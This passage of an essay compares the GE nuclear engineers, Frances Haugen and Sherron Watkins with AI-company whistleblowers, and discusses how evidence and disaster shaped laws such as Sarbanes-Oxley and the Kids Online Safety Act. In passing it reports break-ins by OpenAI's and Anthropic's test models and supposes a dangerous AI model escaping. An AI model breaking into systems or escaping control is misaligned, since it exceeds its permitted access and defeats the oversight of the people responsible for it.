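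These laws may have helped defeat Proposition 15 by making its harsher terms seem premature to undecided voters. The laws also gave some of the proposition's supporters much of what they wanted, since nobody expected the reprocessing technology to be ready for many years. The waste law was still blocking new plants in California in 2025, according to the Committee to Bridge the Gap.

It is hard to say how much of this the engineers achieved, but they probably strengthened a campaign that would have put pressure on the legislature without them. Even before February, the threat of Proposition 15 gave legislators a reason to offer something milder. The campaign also had other prominent experts, including the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, who co-wrote the official argument for the proposition, according to the ballot archive of UC Law San Francisco.

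Public attention to the three men faded after the vote but returned in 2011, when a tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima plant and containments failed at three GE-designed reactors. Bridenbaugh, who had worked on that plant, helped explain the disaster to reporters. The failures supported his general distrust of the containment more than his specific claim about the sudden forces an accident would put on it.

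### Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen brought a different kind of evidence than the engineers had. She joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager, working first on political misinformation and then on counter-espionage. In 2021 she filed complaints with the SEC and gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021).

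The documents included the company's own research on Instagram, in which 32% of those asked said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. According to techyes' *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024), the company replied that the research showed its commitment to understanding difficult issues. In saying so, the company conceded that the research was real, so the argument moved on to what it meant. A survey like this can't establish that Instagram caused lasting harm, because it relies on people's own accounts of what affected them, but it does show that the company had reason to investigate.

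In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, Haugen (2021) told senators that Facebook had "infinite resources, which it could use to destroy me". How much the disclosure harmed her is less clear than what she feared.

Frances Haugen testified about Facebook to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 and to a House subcommittee on 1 December. In her written statement to the Senate, she made transparency the first priority, called for outside researchers to have full access to the company's data, and compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that could only watch cars drive down the highway. Two days after the Senate hearing, Fortune (2021) cited the long fight over tobacco as a guide to how slowly Congress might act.

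In February 2022 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. Its central provision was a duty of care that platforms would owe to children. That was a different remedy from the one Haugen had put first, and its history since then has been slow:

- 2024: the Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3, but it never reached the House floor, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Meta, as Facebook's parent company now calls itself, had helped to derail it.
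- May 2025: senators introduced a new version with more than 75 co-sponsors, according to Loeb & Loeb (2026), a law firm.
- June 2026: the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117 but left out the duty of care, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reported.
- August 2026: a Senate committee unanimously approved a version that kept the duty of care, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

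The two chambers had still not agreed when Meta settled with US states on 26 August. The company promised to pay billions of dollars and change its products to resolve claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) pointed out that the settlement binds only Meta and does not change the law. In mid-November, senators were hoping to use the annual defence bill to pass a separate measure that would let more victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

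Haugen's disclosure was still useful more than four years after she first appeared in Congress. In May, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) published written testimony that cited it as evidence that the company had known about the harm. A lawyer or senator can use an internal study without deciding whether the person who leaked it has good judgement. Her documents probably helped the states' case too, but the states had other evidence and spent years on the litigation, so the settlement wasn't due to her alone.

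### Watkins and the fall of Enron

On 22 August 2001, Sherron Watkins met Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, and told him that four financial structures called the Raptors were hiding losses. She took her warning to him rather than to the press or a regulator, and she expected him to call in a crisis team. Instead, she writes in *A History of Corporate Whistleblower Protection Laws* (Watkins, 2021), the company moved her from the 49th floor to the 16th and gave her no real work. She had about $40,000 in savings, and her lawyer's retainer was $10,000.

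Two days after the meeting, Enron's outside lawyers advised the company on the risks of firing an employee who reports improper accounting. They wrote that Texas law "does not currently protect corporate whistleblowers", but warned that a lawsuit could give the other side access to Enron's books, which may be why she kept her job.

Enron disclosed a $618 million quarterly loss on 16 October, and The Wall Street Journal ran front-page reports on its dealings that week. The company was bankrupt by early December, and the public still knew nothing of Watkins's warning. In January 2002, a congressional employee found her memos in a box of documents that investigators had subpoenaed from Enron. Someone leaked them to The Washington Post, and Watkins testified in February.

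Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill on corporate fraud on 12 March 2002. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002*, called the lawyers' email about Watkins "shocking" and listed the lack of protection for corporate whistleblowers among six faults in the law. Congress put the bill's whistleblower protections into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed that July, eleven months after Watkins met Lay.

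Section 806, the whistleblower section, covers reports to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. An employee who proves retaliation gets their job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has much of the same design.

Watkins's experience clearly influenced this section of the law. Leahy told the Senate that without such a whistleblower there was "no way we could have known about this", according to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers. He overstated her role in exposing the wider scandal, since reporters had begun exposing Enron's partnerships three months before anyone outside the company read her memos. Congress saw in her case an example of what was wrong with the law, but its reason to act was the company's collapse, which had cost thousands of employees and investors their savings. By the time of the final vote, WorldCom,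 a telecommunications company, had become another major accounting scandal.

Within hours of the signing, White House staff issued an interpretation of the section that, according to Watkins, would have limited its protection to people who helped congressional investigations. Leahy and Charles Grassley, who had written the section together, objected in a letter reproduced in the Congressional Record. Grassley later sponsored the AI bill.

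### Did evidence or disaster matter more?

| | GE engineers | Haugen | Watkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Expert opinion | Internal research | Memos on the accounts |
| Had the harm happened? | No major accident | Partly, but its cause was in dispute | Yes, before the memos became public |
| First hearing | 16 days after they resigned | October 2021 | Nearly six months after she warned Lay |
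| Law | Three state laws in four months, with other causes | No federal duty of care by August 2026 | Federal law in eleven months |

Insiders are in the weakest position when they have neither documents nor a disaster to point to, and most AI insiders have had neither. But three cases aren't enough to separate the effect of documents from the effect of harm, because the one that quickly led to a federal law had both.

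The financial crisis of 2008 suggests that harm prompts lawmakers to act more than warnings do. Employees at Citigroup, Lehman Brothers and other companies had reported problems before the crash, and the Labor Department had rejected the complaints they filed under Sarbanes-Oxley. Watkins describes how, after the crash, Congress went back through those complaints, by then years old, to look for people who had tried to warn of it. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which strengthened protections for whistleblowers.

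Documents seem to matter most to people who have to prove something. Watkins's testimony gave prosecutors and investors' lawyers leads to follow. Minor's letter, by contrast, is good evidence of what he believed in 1976 but poor evidence of what GE knew. An AI researcher's warning is therefore more likely to be useful in five years if she gives regulators dated test results, where the law allows it.

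### Where the comparison with AI fails

The industry the GE engineers criticised already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the hearings, the congressional committee sent questions on 15 March 1976 to the commission's safety advisers, who replied on 12 April (Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*). No agency has a similar responsibility for frontier AI in the United States, so a researcher's warning can go unanswered even if Congress takes it seriously. Having a regulator also helped the nuclear industry, because opponents of Proposition 15 could argue that strict federal rules already kept the plants safe, an argument AI companies can't yet make.

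California could also stop a reactor by refusing permission to build it in the state. But a state that banned a dangerous AI model would still be exposed to it if a company trained the model elsewhere and it escaped, or if criminals used it from abroad.

Unlike most of the AI insiders, Haugen handed over internal records. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, and Mrinank Sharma could only mention the internal documents he had written. Facebook's leaders disputed Haugen's account, whereas Anthropic's chief executive said he largely agreed with Coxon. That agreement makes the AI warnings easier to believe, but it leaves less for a congressional hearing to uncover.

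Enron is the least reassuring comparison. Accounting fraud was already illegal, so Congress could protect people who reported it without first deciding what companies should be forbidden to do. Lawmakers could also wait until Enron collapsed and still protect later investors, but they could not pass a law after AI caused human extinction. A smaller disaster might prompt Congress to act in time, but the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models had led only to bills and inquiries by December 2026.

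### The whistleblowers few people remember

These three cases are a biased sample, because people remember whistleblowers who reached Congress or whose fears came true. Warnings that were ignored or turned out to be wrong mostly disappear from the record. Someone who looked only at famous cases would therefore overestimate how often whistleblowers are right and how often anyone listens.

Others also raised concerns about Enron before it collapsed, at least one of them long before Watkins did. The Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned a senior risk manager who said he had begun warning of improper partnerships in 1999 and later resigned. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, apparently took one of its partners off the account after he expressed doubts in 2000. A financial adviser said UBS Paine Webber fired him for telling clients to sell their Enron shares. Most people remember Watkins instead,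 largely because investigators found her memos when the country wanted to know what had gone wrong.

Official complaint records are a better sample because they include people who never became famous. By September 2008, the Labor Department had ruled for the whistleblower in 17 of the 1,273 complaints it had received under Sarbanes-Oxley (about 1.3%), according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Watkins. It had dismissed another 841, which she blames on a gap in the law's coverage of subsidiaries that Congress closed in 2010. The other 415 presumably include settlements, withdrawals and open cases, so more than 1.3% of the employees probably got something.

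These figures measure whether employees won their own cases, not whether their warnings changed anything. An employee can lose her case even if her report leads to an investigation, or win it while the fraud continues. To estimate how often whistleblowing changes policy, researchers would have to track what companies, regulators and legislators did about each report in a complete set, including the mistaken ones. They would also need to compare these with similar problems that nobody reported, since some reforms would have happened anyway.
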